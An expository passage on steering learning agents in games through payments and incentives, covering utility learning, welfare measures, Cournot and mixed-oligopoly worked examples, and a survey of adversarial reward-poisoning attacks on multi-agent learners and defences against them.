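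The method reveals only how an agent compares its own actions. It can't detect help or harm from other agents' choices if the agent's own action doesn't change the amount. Zhang, Chen and colleagues consider these comparisons sufficient for most practical purposes, and they are enough to predict behaviour, but a planner who wants to maximize the agents' welfare needs to know more. In the stag hunt where a hare is worth 2 and a shared stag is worth 3 to each hunter, suppose each hunter also loses 4 whenever the other hunts stag, because the chase tramples his crops. Neither can avoid this loss by changing his own action, so both behave as before and the steerer infers the same preferences. But hunting stag together now leaves each of them with −1, compared with 2 from hunting hare. A planner relying on their behaviour could steer them to the worse equilibrium without learning that it is worse.

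Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that a steerer who starts with no knowledge of the agents' utilities can estimate them and then use the estimates to steer. After subtracting its payments, the steerer's average result over T rounds comes within order T^(−1/4) of the best possible. It may go on paying forever if the outcome is worth more to it than the payments.

### Learning and steering at the same time

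Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, also search for the switching point. They avoid the problem of memory by giving each test a new label, called a context, and assuming that agents start learning afresh in each new context. For one agent and one action, the search works as follows.

1. The steerer keeps a range that contains the switching point. It tests two payments, a quarter and three quarters of the way along the range, each for many rounds.
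2. If the agent takes the action in at least three quarters of the rounds, the steerer concludes that the switching point is below the payment or only slightly above it. If the agent takes it in at most a quarter of the rounds, the steerer concludes the opposite. Anything in between is inconclusive, but this can't happen in both tests because the switching point can't be close to both payments.
3. The steerer narrows the range by at least a sixth and tests again.

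When there are other agents, the steerer pays them enough to keep their actions fixed during the test. It must repeat the search for every combination of their actions, so the number of rounds is of order Mn³/ε², where M is the number of joint actions. For ten agents with two actions each and an accuracy of 0.1, this is about 10⁸ rounds, ignoring constants. A ten-agent game with smooth utilities can be far simpler to learn, because its Hessian at the equilibrium would have only 100 entries.

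In their full method, Learn-Compute-Steer, the steerer uses about T^(3/4) of the T rounds for such tests. In the other rounds, it privately recommends moves to the agents. Using its latest estimates, it chooses the recommendations that seem best for its goal while giving no agent a reason to disobey. It pays each agent T^(−1/8) when everyone obeys, and pays an obedient agent up to 8nT^(1/8) when another agent disobeys. Yorulmaz and Başar prove that, with high probability, average payments fall as T^(−1/8) and the shortfall from the best outcome falls as T^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors.

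Over T = 10⁸ rounds, the steerer spends about a million on tests. In the remaining 99 million, each agent receives a bonus of 0.1 whenever everyone obeys, with utilities scaled from 0 to 1. If everyone always obeys, each agent collects 9.9 million in bonuses. In a two-agent game, an agent that obeys when the other doesn't receives a larger payment, which can reach 160. Cutting the regular bonus from 0.1 to 0.01 would take 10¹⁶ rounds. At one round per second, 10⁸ rounds last about three years, and 10¹⁶ rounds last more than 300 million years.

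The proven bound on payments is weaker still. It multiplies T^(−1/8) by an unspecified constant and a logarithmic factor. That factor is about 6.7 for two agents with two actions each at 95% confidence. Average payments have the same exponent when a mediator knows the utilities but sees only the moves agents make, so not knowing the utilities isn't the main reason for the slow rate.

Yorulmaz and Başar tested the method on a stag hunt and a simple form of poker. In the stag hunt, the agents began to follow recommendations after a few updates, but the steerer took much longer to settle on recommending stag to both. The average payments they report cover only the steering rounds, not the cost of the tests. They acknowledge that the assumption of separate learning under each label is restrictive, and they list relaxing it as future work. A firm, for example, is unlikely to forget last month's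 payments when a planner renames the programme.

A steerer that knows the form of the game can learn while steering, without such labels. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, study agents who share an environment that changes with their actions, such as countries whose emissions drift across borders. The planner knows how actions change the environment but not what each agent wants. Each season, it sets taxes and subsidies from its current estimates and adds small random changes, which shrink over time. Without these changes, it might keep repeating nearly the same incentives and never see the responses that would correct its estimates. They prove that the average excess social cost and the average net budget both approach zero, so taxes eventually cover subsidies. In their model, agents play the equilibrium for the announced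 incentives every season.

### Unknown learning rules

A steerer that knows every agent's utility may still not know how fast the agents learn or how they respond to incentives. Huang and colleagues study a steerer that has a list of possible learning rules, including the true one. It can simulate each rule as often as it likes, but it gets only one attempt with the real agents. Its strategy therefore has to depend on the history of play, because the agents' responses to earlier payments are its only evidence about which rule they follow.

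When the list of possible rules is short, the steerer keeps a probability for each rule, updates the probabilities after every step and uses them to choose payments. Huang and colleagues tested this in the stag hunt with two possible average learning rates, 0.7 and 1.0, and 500 steps of steering. They counted a run as successful if it brought the agents' total utility to within 0.01 of the maximum.

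| Strategy | Success with slow agents | Cost | Success with fast agents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow agents | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Designed for fast agents | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Adapts to the agents | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

The steerer that wrongly assumed fast agents paid too little and usually missed the target. Wrongly assuming slow agents was safer, but the steerer spent almost 50% more than necessary. The adaptive strategy did nearly as well as the correct assumption in both cases, but it only had to distinguish between two rules, and the correct rule was always one of the two.

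When the list of possible rules is long, it is impractical for the steerer to keep a probability for each. Instead, it uses the early steps to make payments chosen to identify the rule, then steers as if its best guess were correct. In a test with ten agents and 59,049 possible combinations of types, this method identified the agents' types almost perfectly after 30 steps, while random payments took more than 300.

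### Changing conditions

The guarantees for learning the utilities or the learning rule assume that these don't change. Suppose a planner charges the three firms 1 per unit to cut their total output from 135 to 120. If the cost of production later rises from 1 to 2 per unit, the firms would make 120 without any charge, and the old charge would reduce their output to 105. Chandak and colleagues point out that a manager who sets charges from collected information has to collect it again whenever conditions change. Their own manager would lower the charge when output fell, unless its adjustments had already become too small. The planner of Zhang, Li and colleagues has a similar weakness, because its random tests shrink over time and may be too small to reveal a later change in preferences quickly.

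### Agents that hold out for more

An agent that understands the scheme may change its behaviour to get more out of it. Most of these methods assume that agents won't do this. Chandak and colleagues describe their players as cooperative or myopic, and the methods that learn utilities through payments assume that agents have low regret.

Suppose an agent needs a subsidy of 0.3 to switch actions but refuses every offer below 0.8. During the tests it loses money by refusing offers between 0.3 and 0.8, so its regret grows. But if the planner then sets a permanent subsidy based on these responses, the agent gains 0.5 in every later round. An agent that looks ahead would accept high regret during a short test to get a higher subsidy afterwards.

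The ten-agent test by Huang and colleagues includes a simple version of this behaviour. Some of their agents, which they call avaricious, learn more slowly when payments exceed a certain level and so may collect them for longer. Below that level they behave like the other agents, so small payments don't reveal them. A steerer that mistakes them for ordinary agents may raise its payments to speed up their learning and slow it instead. The steerer in the test can handle this because its list of possible agent types includes avaricious ones. However, these agents follow a fixed rule and don't try to conceal their type.

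How much an agent can demand depends on the planner's alternatives. In the star with complements, a planner that can pay only one agent needs at least 0.50 per round to raise total activity by 2.60 through the centre, or 1.07 through a leaf. A centre that knows this can refuse anything much below 1.07, about twice the 0.50 minimum. If the planner can pay all three leaves, it needs only 0.36, so the centre can no longer get even 0.50.

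## When the new outcome is better, and for whom

In the three-firm market, raising or lowering firm 1's best response by 2 units moves the equilibrium by a distance of about 3.3. One of these shifts increases the total welfare of firms and consumers, and the other reduces it by almost the same amount.

### A test for small shifts

Let W(x) be welfare at the joint choice x, let x\* be the old equilibrium, and let d be the displacement that steering causes. For a small shift, welfare changes by approximately

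ΔW ≈ ∇W(x\*) · d = Σⱼ (∂W/∂xⱼ) · dⱼ

The welfare gradient ∇W lists how much welfare changes when each agent does slightly more. The displacement d comes from the game Hessian, as before. If the dot product of ∇W and d is positive, the shift helps. Reversing the shift reverses d, so a planner who can push an agent either way can almost always raise welfare a little if it knows which way to push. The exception is when the product is zero, as it is when the old equilibrium already maximizes welfare.

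At an equilibrium away from the limits on actions, an agent that slightly increases its action barely changes its own utility. If welfare is the sum of utilities, each entry of the welfare gradient therefore measures only how one agent's action affects the others. Selfish learners ignore these effects, so their learning does not ensure that a new equilibrium is better than the old one.

In the three-firm market, an extra unit from any firm lowers the price by 0.05. The other two firms sell 45 units each, so each loses 2.25, and consumers save 6.75 on the 135 units they buy. Each entry of the gradient is therefore 2.25 if welfare includes consumers and firms, and −4.5 if it includes only firms. When s = 2, the displacement (3, −1, −1) adds one unit to total output, so the test predicts that welfare rises by 2.25 on the first measure and falls by 4.5 on the second. The exact changes are 2.23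 and −4.55.

Higher output can reduce total welfare, even when consumers' gains are included. Suppose two of the firms have a unit cost of 2 and make 46 units each, while the third has a unit cost of 3.2 and makes 22. If a planner raises the third firm's best response by 2, it makes 25 units and the others make 45 each. The price falls and consumers gain 5.73, but total welfare drops by 1.33 because three high-cost units have replaced two low-cost ones. Raising a low-cost firm's best response by 2 instead would increase welfare by 3.48.

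### Who gains in the three-firm market

The next table gives the full results when all three firms have a unit cost of 1. Consumers' welfare is their surplus, the difference between the most they would pay and what they do pay. It equals 0.025 times the square of total output.

| | Before steering | Change when s = 2 | Change when s = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 101.25 | +4.35 | −4.65 |
| Each rival | 101.25 | −4.45 | +4.55 |
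| All three firms | 303.75 | −4.55 | +4.45 |
| Consumers | 455.63 | +6.78 | −6.73 |
| Firms and consumers | 759.38 | +2.23 | −2.28 |

A planner who counts only the firms would push firm 1's output down, raising prices as a cartel would. One who also counts consumers would push it up. Both could sincerely describe this as steering for social good.

The table leaves out any payment to firm 1. A subsidy moves money from the planner to the firm, so it doesn't change the total if the planner's money counts as much as the firm's and raising it has no cost of its own.

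### How far one firm can take the market

If a planner pushes firm 1 to its capacity of 50 units, each rival makes 43⅓ and total welfare rises from 759.4 to 763.1. Welfare would be highest, at 810, if the firms made 180 units in total, because the price would then equal the unit cost of 1. Steering firm 1 closes about 7% of that gap. However, three firms with a capacity of 50 can make only 150 units, which gives a welfare of 787.5. Against that more realistic target, the planner closes about 13% of the gap. The planner needs an open subsidy of at least 0.56 per round, by the same calculation as before.

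Without the capacity limit, steering firm 1 could achieve the full 810, but firm 1 would have to make all 180 units itself while its rivals closed down. It would earn nothing from the market, although it could earn 405 by cutting its output to 90. The planner would therefore have to pay it at least 405 per round for a welfare gain of 50.6.

Steering all three firms again costs the planner less than steering only firm 1, and it affects the firms' profits more evenly. The planner can get the same total output as with firm 1 at capacity by raising every firm's best response by 1.11, which costs at least 0.19 per round instead of 0.56. Each firm's profit then falls by 2.55, whereas steering only firm 1 raises its profit by 7.08 and lowers each rival's by 7.36.

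### Owners who steer their own firms

Firm 1 profits from being pushed to produce more, even without a subsidy, so its owner has a reason to arrange the push. Economists call this strategic delegation. The owner rewards a manager for sales as well as profit, which makes the manager produce more than a profit-maximizer would. If rivals know about the contract, they produce less. John Vickers published an early version of the idea in 1985. Steven Sklivas developed it in 1987, as did Fershtman and Judd in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*.

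In the three-firm market without capacity limits, the best contract for firm 1's owner raises firm 1's output to 90 units and cuts each rival's to 30. Firm 1 then earns 135 instead of 101.25, while each rival's profit falls to 45. But the rivals' owners can write such contracts too, and if all three choose their best contracts, each firm makes 54 units and earns only 48.6. The owners therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. Consumers benefit, and total welfare rises to 801.9, far closer to the optimum than a planner could get by pushing firm 1 to its capacity.

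This favorable result depends on the firms competing in quantities. Fershtman and Judd show that when firms set prices for differentiated products, owners instead reward managers for additional sales by less than the profit those sales add. Managers then compete less aggressively, which lets the firms keep prices higher at their customers' expense. In both markets, owners change their own manager's objective to raise their own profit, and any public gain is a side effect that depends on how rivals respond.

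### A firm that aims at welfare

A government that owns one of the firms could tell it to maximize welfare. Economists call a market with such a firm a mixed oligopoly. The survey *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises* gives the usual rationale that a public firm can regulate a market from within by pursuing social welfare. This is the most direct form of one-agent steering, but it can backfire.

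De Fraja and Delbono (1989), in *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly*, compared four regimes for a market with one public firm and several private ones. They found that when the market has enough firms, a public firm that wants to maximize welfare does best by maximizing profit.

The result relies on costs that rise with output, so it doesn't apply to the three-firm market as it stands. The next example instead has four firms, no capacity limits and the same price formula. Making q units costs 0.025q², so each extra unit costs more than the last. The four regimes then give these results.

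| Regime | Public firm's output | Each private firm's output | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public firm maximizes profit | 33.3 | 33.3 | 777.8 |
| Public firm maximizes welfare, taking the others' outputs as given | 57.1 | 28.6 | 775.5 |
| Public firm maximizes welfare, allowing for the others' responses | 43.8 | 31.3 | 781.3 |
| Government sets every firm's output | 40 | 40 | 800 |

In the second regime, the public firm expands until its last unit costs as much as the price, 2.86. The private firms respond by producing less, although their last units cost only 1.43 each. Total output rises by 9.5 units, which is worth 29.5 to consumers, but total production costs rise by 31.7. This is the same problem as when the planner pushed up the high-cost firm, and it appears only when there are enough private firms to cut back. With two private firms instead of three, welfare is still slightly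 higher with a welfare-maximizing public firm than with a profit-maximizing one, at 722.2 compared with 720.

A public firm that moves first can avoid the mistake, because it can always choose the profit-maximizing output if nothing else is better. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Welfare Maximizing Oligopolist* (De Fraja and Delbono, 1986) found that when all firms move at once, the outcome is generally inefficient, meaning that another outcome would make someone better off and nobody worse off. The order of moves matters for policy, and Capuano and De Feo (2009) observe that privatization recommendations depend crucially on the type of competition assumed.

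A planner should therefore work out where the whole group will settle and choose the shift that makes that outcome best, rather than just give the steered agent the planner's own objective. Here, the best shift leads the public firm to produce 43.8. It closes only 16% of the gap between 777.8 and 800, although no firm is at a limit, because reaching 800 requires every firm to produce more, and raising one firm's output makes the others reduce theirs.

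### Which measure of welfare

So far, welfare has meant a sum over whoever is included, but other measures can rank the same outcomes differently. If only the firms count and the planner cares about the worst-off firm, steering firm 1 in either direction does harm in the three-firm market. Pushing firm 1 up by 2 lowers the smallest profit from 101.25 to 96.8, and pushing firm 1 down by 2 lowers it to 96.6. Weighting the sum can also reverse the ranking. A planner who gives firm 1 more than about twice the weight of each rival would push firm 1 up, even without counting consumers.

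Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) argue in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* that the right measure depends on which comparisons between agents are meaningful. They draw on results from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group ranking. These results assume that an outcome ranks above another if every agent prefers it, and that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on the agents' utilities under those two outcomes.

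| What the planner can compare across agents | Measure that follows |
|---|---|
| Who is better off, but not the sizes of gains | Utility of the worst-off agent |
| Sizes of gains, but not who is better off | Weighted sum of utilities |
| Both | Average utility plus a term that depends on how unequal the utilities are |
| Neither | No measure meets both requirements |

If the measure must also treat all agents alike, the weights in the sum must be equal. The planner can partly avoid the problem in the last case by fixing a benchmark outcome and letting it affect the ranking. It can then multiply the agents' gains over the benchmark, each raised to some power, and changing the units of one agent's utility won't change the ranking. But this measure requires every agent to do at least as well as at the benchmark. If the benchmark is the old equilibrium, the planner can't use the measure to judge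 either shift of firm 1, because each makes some agent worse off.

Firms report profits in the same currency, so a planner can compare their gains, and adding them up is defensible. Adding up gains is harder to defend when the agents are people, because the same amount of money or time can matter far more to one person than to another. Shilov and colleagues give the example of ride-hailing, where minimizing the sum of waiting times can leave people in remote areas waiting much longer than everyone else.

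### Leaving nobody worse off

A planner can avoid some of these comparisons by requiring that nobody loses. Economists call this condition individual rationality, since an agent that expects to lose has a reason to leave. Steering firm 1 alone never meets this condition in the three-firm market, because an upward push hurts the rivals and a downward push hurts firm 1. The planner would have to compensate the losers to meet it.

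In *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026) show when a regulator can compensate agents without outside money. The regulator moves money between agents, so the payments always sum to zero. Because these payments don't change the agents' total payoff, they can leave every agent at least as well off as before only if that total is at least as high at the target as it was before. This condition is also sufficient, because the regulator can then give each agent its old payoff plus some share of any surplus. The compensation is a fixed sum that doesn't depend on the recipient's action, so it doesn't change anyone's incentives.

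In the three-firm market, whether the winners can compensate the losers again depends on whether consumers are included. If the planner pushes firm 1 down by 2, the firms together gain 4.45. The rivals can pay firm 1 the 4.65 it loses and still have money left, and an equal split would make every firm better off by 1.48. Consumers lose 6.73, but they aren't party to the arrangement. If the planner pushes firm 1 up, the firms lose 4.55 in total, so the rivals can be fully compensated only if consumers contribute. The rivals need 8.9, more than the consumers' gain of 6.78, so firm 1 would also have to contribute at least 2.13 of its own gain.

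Yan and colleagues show that with three or more agents, the regulator can reach the best outcome by its chosen welfare measure, as long as the sum of payoffs doesn't fall. With two agents, the regulator has less freedom to design incentives, because whatever one agent receives, the other pays. The outcome must then also be one where a small change in at least one agent's action would leave the sum of payoffs unchanged.

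An outcome that maximizes total utility can still leave some agents worse off unless they are compensated. One example is a network of 86 firms that reduce each other's costs through joint research. When the links are weak, a firm gains from the move to the optimum if twice the total number of partnerships its partners have is greater than the square of its own number. Six of the firms fail this test. The centre of the star with three leaves also fails, because it has three partnerships and its partners have three in total, which gives 6 against 9. With a link strength of 0.05 and standalone returns of 1, the centre's utility falls from 0.671 to 0.670, while each leaf's rises from 0.560 to 0.567. The centre loses more utility from its extra effort than it gets back from the leaves, but they gain more than enough to compensate it.

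Yan and colleagues also describe what they call the agent priority paradox, in which giving one agent priority can stop every agent from gaining, including that one. If the regulator maximizes a weighted sum with very unequal weights, the best allowed target often leaves no surplus, so every agent ends up with its old payoff.

The paradox arises partly because the weighted sum used to measure welfare counts payoffs before compensation. Once the regulator restores everyone's old payoffs, the weighted sum of what the agents actually receive is unchanged. A regulator who wanted to favour one agent would do better to maximize the unweighted sum and give that agent the whole surplus, which the method allows.

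In one of the paper's simulations, four firms set prices and the regulator weights their payoffs 1, 10, 13 and 4. At the new equilibrium, every price is 8% to 30% higher, and the weighted sum of payoffs before transfers has risen. But every firm ends with the same payoff as before and consumers are worse off, so the new outcome is worse by any measure that includes consumers. Yan and colleagues present this as a way to control prices without harming companies, perhaps to counter deflation.

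These results assume that the regulator knows every agent's payoffs, though not how quickly each agent adjusts. Private information makes the task harder. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) cites the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem that no mechanism can always be efficient while also balancing its budget, attracting voluntary participants and giving them no reason to deviate. Yan and colleagues note that such impossibility results apply to certain games in which agents lack information about each other. Their own model doesn't include such games.

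### Charging every agent for its effects on others

A planner with authority over every agent can directly correct the effects that agents ignore. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate charge per unit of action for each agent. The charge equals the agent's externality, which is the cost of its last unit to society minus the cost to the agent. If the unit benefits others, the charge is negative and becomes a subsidy. Under this charge, an agent that reduces its own cost also reduces the cost to society, so the agents' equilibrium coincides with the social optimum.

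Like Chandak and colleagues' manager, the planner can find the right charges by adjusting them more slowly than the agents learn. At each step, it moves every agent's charge part of the way toward that agent's current externality. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that if this process settles, it settles at the social optimum, provided the game has a single social optimum and a single equilibrium under any given charges. In their two-road example, methods that instead adjust charges step by step in whatever direction lowers the social cost can stop at charges that leave the traffic badly divided.

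Suppose the planner in the three-firm market counts consumers and ignores capacity limits. A firm holds back because each extra unit lowers the price it gets for its other units, but this loss to the firm is a gain to its customers. The correct subsidy is therefore 0.05 per unit for every unit the firm makes. If the firms start out equal, the process settles at 60 units each with a subsidy of 3 per unit, and welfare reaches 810. (Any other division of 180 units would be equally good, so the optimum isn't unique as the theorem requires, but every resting point of the process still has the right total.)

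If the planner counts only the firms, the same rule produces a tax. Each extra unit a firm makes costs its rivals 0.05 for every unit they make, and the process settles at 30 units per firm with a tax of 3 per unit. Total profit before the tax reaches its maximum of 405, but the price rises from 3.25 to 5.5 and total welfare falls from 759.4 to 607.5. The planner taxes the firms 3 per unit, rather than subsidizing them by the same amount, only because it doesn't count consumers.

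*Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by the same group, applies the rule to Cournot markets with a planner who counts the firms' profits and an environmental cost but not consumers. The planner therefore taxes output both because production pollutes and because it lowers rival firms' profits. If the planner also counted consumers, only the pollution would be a reason for a tax. The paper proves that the process converges if the weight on environmental damage exceeds the slope of the price line. This condition is not necessary, since the three-firm examples converge with no environmental cost.

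Gemp and colleagues pursue the same goal by having agents share rewards instead of paying a planner. Each agent starts by minimizing only its own losses and gradually adjusts how much of them to share with the others. It keeps the current mixture while its results improve and changes it when they get worse. In tests that included a traffic network and a prisoner's dilemma, this improved outcomes for the group and for each agent. But firms that shared all their profits equally would have an incentive to act as a cartel and cut their total output to 90, just as under the tax of 3. This outcome would be perfectly efficient by Gemp and colleagues' measure, which counts the agents' total loss but leaves out the effects on anyone outside the group.

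Steering all the firms can raise welfare much more than steering one, but it takes more money and authority. If a planner induces all three firms to produce at their full capacity of 50 each, welfare rises by 28.1 to 787.5. Each firm could then earn 5 more by cutting its output to 40, so the open subsidies must total at least 15 per round. Steering firm 1 alone costs at least 0.56 and adds 3.7 to welfare. To steer all three, the planner also needs to know how each firm's output affects the others and must be able to pay or charge every firm.

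## The attacker's version and the defences against it

An attacker faces the same problem as a planner. Suppose a steerer changes the agents' rewards by r, the group then settles at x̃(r), and the change costs C(r). With a budget of B, the two problems are

planner: choose r to maximize W(x̃(r)), with C(r) ≤ B

attacker: choose r to maximize A(x̃(r)), with C(r) ≤ B

Here W is the welfare of a stated group, and A is the attacker's objective, such as its own profit or the lowest possible W. The planner and the attacker differ only in their target. How the agents learn, where the equilibrium moves and what a given change costs don't depend on whether the steerer is pursuing W or A.

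In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2023) let the attacker choose any reward function and push the agents toward whatever behaviour maximizes it. One example is the total reward of a subset of the agents. If the subset includes every agent, the attacker has the same objective as a benevolent planner who maximizes total reward.

### Game redesign

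*Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) offers one method for both benevolent planners and malicious attackers. The designer knows the game and can raise or lower every player's payoff in every round. The players are no-regret learners who see only their own payoffs.

Let uᵢ† be player i's original payoff when everyone plays the target, M the number of players, and d the number who take their target action in a given round. The designer picks a margin ρ and gives player i

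- uᵢ† + (1 − d/M) · ρ if it takes its target action
- uᵢ† − (d/M) · ρ if it doesn't

A player that abandons its target action lowers d by one and loses (1 − 1/M) · ρ, whatever the others do, so the target action is strictly dominant. When everyone complies, d equals M and each player gets its original payoff uᵢ†, so the designer makes no change. Each departure adds a fixed amount to a player's regret, so with standard learning algorithms the number of rounds off target and the total cost grow only as √T.

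The target doesn't have to be an equilibrium of the original game, because the designer can make the alternatives worse, for example with a fine or a false report. In k-implementation terms, the designer pays nothing once everyone complies. But Ma and colleagues point out that the players in their setting have to find the target by trial and error, so the designer still pays in the early rounds.

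They simulated four games, and the table gives the share of rounds in which all players chose the target.

| Rounds | Volunteer's dilemma | Shared pasture | Prisoner's dilemma | Rock-paper-scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 60% | 41% | 85% | 34% |
| 10⁵ | 82% | 77% | 94% | 60% |
| 10⁶ | 94% | 92% | 98% | 76% |
| 10⁷ | 98% | 98% | 99% | 88% |

The volunteer's dilemma is the main example of a benevolent design. Three players each decide whether to volunteer, and a volunteer gets 0. A player who doesn't volunteer gains 1 if someone else does, but everyone loses 10 if nobody does. The designer wants all three to volunteer. In the redesigned game, a player who doesn't volunteer when the other two do loses 2/3 instead of gaining 1. The average cost per round falls from 0.98 over 10⁴ rounds to 0.05 over 10⁷.

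By these payoffs, though, the target of having all three players volunteer is no improvement. In every equilibrium without randomization, exactly one player volunteers and the payoffs add up to 2. When all three volunteer, the payoffs add up to 0, so two players are worse off and nobody is better off. Even without a designer, no-regret learners would average at least 0 in the long run, because always volunteering guarantees 0. The design raises welfare only if the extra volunteers help someone whose benefit the payoffs don't count.

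The prisoner's dilemma is the malicious example. Each prisoner loses 2 if both stay silent and 4 if both confess. If only one confesses, the confessor loses 1 and the other loses 5. A mafia boss who wants both to stay silent changes those last two losses to 2.5 and 1.5 respectively. Both prisoners learn to stay silent and lose 2 each instead of 4, so the attack leaves its targets better off. The harm falls on outsiders, such as the mafia's future victims, so someone who looked only at the players' payoffs would approve of the mafia's design and reject the one for volunteers.

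The mafia boss has to change both prisoners' payoffs. If he could change only one prisoner's, that prisoner would stay silent and the other would still confess.

The shared pasture is a more convincing case of benevolence. Two farmers graze sheep, which sell for less as the pasture gets more crowded. Left alone, they graze 12 sheep each and earn 29.4, but with 10 each they would earn 31.6.

In rock-paper-scissors, the designer makes one player choose rock and the other paper, so the same player always loses. This is harder because the loser already gets the lowest payoff in the game, so the designer can't make the alternatives look any worse. Ma and colleagues solve this by changing the payoffs over time. At first, the loser does better with rock than with any other move. That advantage then fades, and the game approaches one in which that player loses whatever it does. The total cost over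 T rounds grows as T^(3/4). In another version, the designer reports only ordinary wins and losses to make the redesign harder to detect. This works almost as well.

### Points of entry

An attacker can influence a group in several ways. It can falsify the rewards that an agent observes, as in the utility shift. It can also pay real bribes, but these have the same minimum as a planner's subsidy, so keeping firm 1 at 48 units in the three-firm market would cost at least 0.2 per round indefinitely. Some attackers can override an agent's actions. An attacker may also be a participant that influences the others only through its own behaviour.

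Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026), in *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, analyse a participant of this last kind. Under bandit feedback, agents have to experiment, and their slope estimates are right on average only if the other agents' experiments are unrelated to their own. Suppose firm 2 finds out in each round whether firm 1 is about to produce slightly more or slightly less than its base output, and shifts its own output in the same direction. Whenever firm 1 expands, the price drops further than it otherwise would, so firm 1 underestimates how profitable expanding is.

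If firm 2 moves by κ units for every unit of firm 1's deviation, firm 1's average slope estimate becomes

v₁ + κ · ∂u₁/∂x₂

In the three-firm market, the extra term is −0.05κx₁. With κ = 0.5, firm 1 settles at 32.7 units and its rivals at 49.1 each. Firm 1's profit falls from 101.25 to 80.3, while firm 2's rises to 120.5. Firm 3 gains just as much without doing anything, and customers pay 3.45 instead of 3.25.

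Firm 1 observes only genuine profits. It could earn 3.3 more per round by making 40.9 units, so its regret grows every round, even though its algorithm is supposed to prevent this. The usual guarantees against such regret assume that rivals can't see the current round's coin toss.

The deceiver can gain even with imperfect information. In Tang and colleagues' simulation, two players divided their demand between two shared resources, and the deceiver received a noisy signal in 75% of rounds. Its net benefit still rose from about 8.1 to 9.3. The effect weakens in proportion to the share of signals missed. The equilibrium moves only if the deceiver's action affects the victim's payoff, and the deceiver gains from a small shift only if the victim's action also affects the deceiver's payoff.

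A planner who runs firm 2 could use the same method in reverse. Firm 2 would cut its output by about 0.13 units for each unit firm 1 deviates upward, and raise it by the same amount for each unit firm 1 deviates downward. This would lead firm 1 to produce at its capacity of 50 units. Total welfare would rise as much as it does with the subsidy in the previous section, but firm 2 would lose 7.36 per round.

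### What false rewards can't do

Liu and Lai study games in which the agents' actions affect both their rewards and the situation they face next. They prove that in some of these games, an attacker that can only falsify rewards within their original range can't hold the agents at its target unless its total tampering grows at least in proportion to the length of play. To tamper less than that, the attacker has to leave the rewards alone when the agents comply. But if the target already gives some agent the worst possible reward, the attacker can't make that agent's alternatives look worse. Liu and Lai prove a similar limit for an attacker that can only override actions.

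Both limits apply to attackers whose interference depends only on the current situation. Ma and colleagues' design for rock-paper-scissors avoids them by changing over time.

An attacker limited to one method can still reach some targets. False rewards are enough if the target's rewards are high enough for the attacker to report a reward for every other action that is lower by more than the agent could gain in the remaining steps. Overriding actions is enough if, in every situation, some joint action would leave all the agents worse off than the target would. The attacker then punishes deviations by sometimes forcing that joint action.

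An attacker who can change both actions and rewards has a much easier job. Whenever an agent departs from its target action, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. It doesn't need to know the game, as long as the target actions always give every agent a positive reward. Suppose two agents each have a regret of at most 1,000 after a million steps, and the target actions always give each agent a reward of at least 0.5. By Liu and Lai's bound, the attacker's total interference over the agents' two million choices is at most 8,000, counting 1 for each action it overrides plus the size of each change in reward. If the attacker doesn't know which target serves it best, it can use about K^(2/3) of K episodes to find out.

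The limit on false rewards matters more to some attackers than to planners. An attacker who wants to ruin an agent may want to give it the worst reward in the game, which a planner's target will seldom do. The limit doesn't hinder the mafia boss, because his target suits both prisoners.

### How malicious players change welfare

*When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) introduced the price of malice, which measures how much efficiency a group loses when some of its members are malicious instead of selfish. A price of 2, for example, means the malicious members double the cost of the worst equilibrium.

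*The Price of Malice*, by Moscibroda and colleagues, considers a network of computers whose owners decide whether to install antivirus software. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads through all the unprotected computers connected to it. Selfish owners install too little protection because they ignore the risk they pass on to others. Malicious owners can make this worse, but the paper reports that they can also improve welfare if the selfish owners are highly risk-averse. Owners who fear that a neighbour's computer is secretly unprotected have more reason to protect their own, which also helps keep the virus from reaching others.

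A malicious player can help the others even when nobody fears it. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou, in *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, study traffic in which ordinary drivers minimize their own delay and a malicious player tries to maximize the drivers' delay. They find that when a malicious player takes over part of the traffic, the remaining drivers can end up better off than before, which they call the "windfall of malice". The malicious player in this result is myopic, meaning it doesn't consider how the others will respond.

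The ten travellers who share a van from the airport show how this can happen. Suppose one of them only wants to raise the others' fares. She leaves the expensive van for the cheap one, which is the same first move a planner would have paid her to make, and the other nine follow one by one to avoid the higher fare. Once all nine have joined her, she returns to the expensive van out of spite, and they pay 2.2 each, down from the original 10.

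In the three-firm market, an attacker who controls firm 1 and wants to hurt its two rivals would make firm 1 produce as much as possible. A planner that includes customers' welfare in its goal would choose the same output for firm 1, because customers gain more than the firms lose.

Players may also be unsure which of the others are malicious. *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* includes cases where this uncertainty lowers the cost of the worst equilibrium, so a steerer's intent to harm does not prove that it caused harm.

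### Slower learning

Yao and colleagues suggest that agents can defend themselves by learning more slowly. When an agent takes smaller steps, each false reward moves it less, and it averages over more rounds before moving far.

Suppose the agents use the algorithm from Yao and colleagues' main simulations, with steps that shrink as t^(−φ), and the attacker's total spending grows as T^ρ. After T rounds, the expected squared distance from the true equilibrium is at most of the order of the largest of

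T^(φ−1), T^(−φ) and T^(ρ − (φ+1)/2)

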